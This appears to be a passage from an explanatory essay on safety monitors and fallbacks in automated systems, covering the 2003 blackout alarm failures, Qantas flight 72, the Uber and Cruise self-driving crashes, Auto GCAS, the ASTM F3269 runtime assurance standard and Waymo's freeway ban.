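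At about 12:15, the estimator's solution stopped matching the measurements because the model still included a line that was out of service. An analyst corrected the model and had a good solution by 13:00. He had switched off the automatic five-minute runs while looking for the fault, and he went to lunch without switching them back on. Nobody noticed until about 14:40. By then a second line, Stuart–Atlanta, had touched a tree and shut down, but the model still included it. An engineer suspected that this line was out, but an operator told him, wrongly, that it was in service. A phone call to the neighbouring grid coordinator at about 15:30 confirmed that it was out. Both programs were fully back in automatic operation at 16:04, two minutes before the failures began to cascade.

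The estimator failed to match the measurements, much as a residual test should when its model is wrong, so it did not give a false all-clear. But MISO had no substitute for it. After a power plant near Cleveland shut down at 13:31, the loss of a major line would overload others, and for most of the afternoon MISO could not calculate this. The outage of the Stuart–Atlanta line mattered only because it disabled the estimator, since the line had no significant effect on the power flows around Cleveland.

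The alarm software at FirstEnergy, the local utility, stalled shortly after 14:14, and there was no second alarm to report the failure. The operators took the lack of alarms to mean that nothing had changed. When another utility phoned at 14:32 about a line that had briefly tripped, FirstEnergy had no alarm or log entry for it. The company's computer staff received automatic pages about failing servers and restarted one at 15:08, but didn't check with the control room that the alarms were working again.

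From 15:05, several of FirstEnergy's main lines touched overgrown trees and shut down. By about 15:46, the only way to prevent the blackout might have been to cut off at least 1,500 megawatts of demand around Cleveland and Akron, and even that may have been too late. If a monitor sends a message only when something is wrong, operators can't tell from its silence whether all is well or the monitor is broken. A regular signal confirming that the monitor is running would let them tell the difference.

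### Spikes 1.2 seconds apart

Qantas flight 72 was cruising at 37,000 feet on 7 October 2008 when its flight computers twice pushed the nose down without any command from the pilots. *In-flight upset* (2011), the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's final report, records that at least 119 people were injured, 12 of them seriously. The first command lasted less than two seconds, but it threw almost everyone not wearing a seat belt against the ceiling.

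The computers need the angle of attack, the angle at which the air meets the wings. Three independent units on the Airbus A330 supply it, and the computers compared the three values. If all three agreed, the computers used the average of the first two. If one of those two differed clearly from the others, the computers used a stored value for 1.2 seconds.

This rule for ignoring a sensor that disagrees with the other two handles a single false spike well. On this flight, however, the first unit produced repeated spikes, and the rule could not handle two that were 1.2 seconds apart. The second spike could then affect the flight controls, even though the system compared three sensors and the other two units worked normally throughout.

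The faulty unit marked its data on the aircraft's attitude as invalid, but sent the false angle-of-attack values as valid. None of its built-in tests checked for this kind of error. The pilots received many spurious warnings, including false reports of faults in both GPS receivers. The ATSB found from maintenance records that a different unit generated a caution about the faulty unit's air data, but only at 05:13 Universal Time, half an hour after the first dive.

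Airbus had used peer reviews, a safety assessment, tests and simulations when it developed the system in the early 1990s. None of them revealed the weakness, because the designers had not fully considered frequent spikes from one unit. Airbus later redesigned the rule.

This is one of the few cases where the operating time is known. The weakness led to an unwanted dive once in more than 28 million flight hours, which was within the limit the certification rules set for an event of this severity. One event gives only a rough estimate of the rate. If such events occur independently at a constant rate, the 95% confidence interval runs from about one in 5 million hours to one in 1.1 billion. The sensor fault occurred three times in 128 million hours of unit operation. One of those occurrences was on the same aircraft two years earlier and did not lead to a dive.

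### A second of suppressed braking

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car operated by Uber killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car drove itself, with one person behind the wheel to supervise. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed what the software did:

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path | Response |
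|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Not moving | None |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Vehicle or unknown, changing several times | Not moving, or along the next lane | None |
| 2.6 to 2.5 | Bicycle | Not moving, then along the next lane | None |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Not moving, partly in the car's way | Plan to steer around it |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Emergency recognised, braking suppressed |
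| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Alert sounds, gradual slowing planned |

The sensors had detected the pedestrian in time. But whenever the software changed its classification of her, it discarded her previous positions, so it could not determine that she was steadily crossing the road. It also was not designed to account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk, although Uber trained its operators to expect this.

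Uber's engineers added the one-second delay because they worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. In an emergency, the software held off braking for one second, or until the operator took over, while it checked the hazard and looked for another path. It did not alert the operator when the delay began. If the car could no longer avoid a collision within its braking limits, the software would not brake hard just to make the impact less severe.

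The worry was reasonable, since most alarms are false when hazards are rare, and needless braking can cause a rear-end crash. In 25 of the 37 earlier crashes and incidents involving Uber's self-driving test cars, another vehicle hit the test car from behind, though this figure doesn't show how many followed needless braking. The NTSB accepted that a short delay can make technical sense in an experimental system. It objected to combining the delay with not braking for an unavoidable crash, because the combination left the operator as the only protection.

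The operator was streaming a television show on her phone and looked down for about five of the last six seconds. The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to see the woman and respond. It also cited research showing that people are worse at detecting an automated system's failures when the system seldom fails. A fallback that depends on human attention can therefore become less reliable as the rest of the system improves.

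Removing the delay alone would have changed little. The recorded speeds put the car about 22 m from the woman when the second began, travelling at 19.3 m/s. Uber also limited how quickly braking could build up, to 5 m/s³. At that rate the speed after t seconds is

19.3 − 2.5t²,

and the car covers the 22 m in about 1.24 s. It would have hit her at about 15.5 m/s (56 km/h), compared with the actual 63 km/h. With the limit of 20 m/s³ that Uber adopted later, and the same maximum braking of 7 m/s², the figure is about 37 km/h. This rough calculation ignores any lag in the brakes, but it shows that the larger loss came earlier, in the four seconds when the software kept mispredicting her path.

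The car was a Volvo with its own emergency braking system. Uber had switched that system off because its radar and the radar in Uber's system could interfere with each other, and because the brakes had no rule for choosing between commands from the two systems. Volvo simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement. Its system avoided the collision in 17 and reduced the impact speed to below 16 km/h in the other three. The simulations assumed ideal sensors, so they probably overstate how well the system would have performed.

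After the crash, Uber left Volvo's system on, kept each object's history when its classification changed, and gradually removed the delay. It reported no increase in hard braking for false hazards. This is weak evidence that the delay was unnecessary, because the cars were now driving on a one-mile loop at no more than 40 km/h, compared with 72 km/h before.

### A stop followed by a harmful manoeuvre

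On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car also hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over and dragged her about 6 m. She survived with serious injuries.

The car had software to detect collisions and choose a response. According to the recall document that Cruise filed with NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, the choice depended on who else was involved, where the impact was and how severe it seemed. In many cases the car would pull out of traffic, and in others it would stay where it was. It could therefore choose the wrong response if it misjudged the collision.

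That picture was wrong about the woman's location, the part of the car that hit her and the car's own position, according to Exponent, the engineering firm Cruise had hired to find the cause (Carrier Management, 2024). She had dropped out of view of the lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light, and the software classified a frontal impact as a side collision, according to Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*. Exponent also concluded that the car could not have predicted the first collision.

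Pulling over makes sense after a minor side impact, because a car stopped in traffic is a hazard. The design was wrong to treat a lack of detections as an empty road immediately after a collision, when someone might be under the car. A proof that the fallback is safe would have the same weakness if it assumed a clear path.

Krisher (2023) reports that Cruise recalled all 950 of its cars and changed the software so that they would remain stationary in similar cases. California had already suspended the company's driverless permits. According to Cruise, one of the state's stated reasons was that the company had not disclosed the dragging at a meeting the next morning.

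### Pulling up at the last moment

The clearest success among these cases is the US Air Force's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which pulls fighter aircraft out of dives. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits it with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. *Auto GCAS*, from the manufacturer Lockheed Martin, reports 12 saves and 13 pilots.

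In one save, a student pilot lost consciousness from the forces of a turn. According to Air Combat Command, his instructor, watching from another aircraft, judged that he had less than four seconds to live. The aircraft then rolled upright, climbed at five times the force of gravity and levelled off.

Six earlier systems that only warned the pilot had not changed the F-16's accident rate per flight hour, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. An unconscious pilot can't respond to a warning, and conscious pilots often found that the warnings came too early. Some ignored them or switched them off.

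According to *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System design, integration, & flight test*, the developers of Auto GCAS therefore gave avoiding nuisance alarms a higher priority than recovering the aircraft. Pilots may switch off a system that gives too many nuisance alarms, and it then cannot protect them. The 1.5-second limit described earlier is meant to prevent these alarms. Test crews later adjusted the predicted flight paths, the recoveries and the altitude margins to increase protection and further reduce nuisance activations, according to Edwards Air Force Base.

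Uber's engineers also delayed intervention to avoid false alarms, but their software waited a fixed one second, even when the collision was 1.2 seconds away. Auto GCAS instead predicts whether the aircraft can still recover and acts before recovery becomes impossible. The Air Force also had an easier prediction problem because the ground doesn't move, and a pull-up is nearly always the right way to avoid it.

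The number of saves leaves out unnecessary recoveries and any crashes the system failed to prevent, so it is not a success rate. Counting saves requires someone to judge whether each aircraft would otherwise have crashed, which is easy when the pilot is unconscious in a steep dive but harder when the pilot might have pulled up a moment later. The Air Force Research Laboratory also states that three quarters of F-16 fatalities involve flying a controllable aircraft into the ground and that Auto GCAS can prevent 98% of these. The 98% is an estimate of what the system can do, not a measured result.

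### What ASTM F3269 asks for

Aviation has a published standard for this kind of design, issued by the standards organisation ASTM. *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), known as F3269, describes how to use runtime assurance when engineers can't fully verify a complex function in advance. The first version appeared in 2017 and grew out of NASA research on small drones. The examples in the standard's appendices include a ground collision avoidance system and an autopilot that uses machine learning.

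The standard's safety monitor may watch the complex function itself, its effect on the aircraft, or both. According to ASTM, the monitor must disengage the function and start a recovery function when the complex function is not operating correctly or is driving the aircraft towards an unsafe state. The monitor can therefore respond to a malfunction before the aircraft is in danger, and to danger even if the function seems to be working normally.

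Designers also have to determine the safe boundaries and which hazards the arrangement covers. AI Standards Hub's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021) requires the protective components to meet the level of assurance that a safety assessment demands. The more harm a failure could cause, the stronger the evidence for the monitor, the switch and the recovery function has to be. As in the Simplex design, most of the assurance effort goes into the simple parts.

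These requirements address several of the failures above. An engineer who had to justify Cruise's recovery function, for example, would have had to consider when pulling over is dangerous. But the requirements' value depends on how completely engineers identify the hazards. The people who carried out the demanding safety process for Airbus's computers did not think of spikes 1.2 seconds apart.

### Fewer injuries and a freeway ban

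Waymo runs driverless taxis in several US cities, and its safety record reflects the whole driving system. The company has found in its own analyses that its cars are involved in far fewer injury crashes than human drivers.

In November 2026, however, California barred Waymo's cars from its freeways. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that the cars had repeatedly driven into active construction zones, and that one had tried to pass police who were holding back traffic. The state called the freeway operations "an imminent hazard to public safety". According to Aguilar Prieto (2026), Waymo then paused freeway rides in the five of its 13 service areas that offered them.

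The two findings are compatible. A car that enters a closed lane without hitting anyone does not add to the count of injury crashes, even if it endangers the workers there. An average over all miles can also hide poor performance in rare situations. Neither finding measures how much a monitor contributed, because a low crash rate could come from driving software that seldom needs one.
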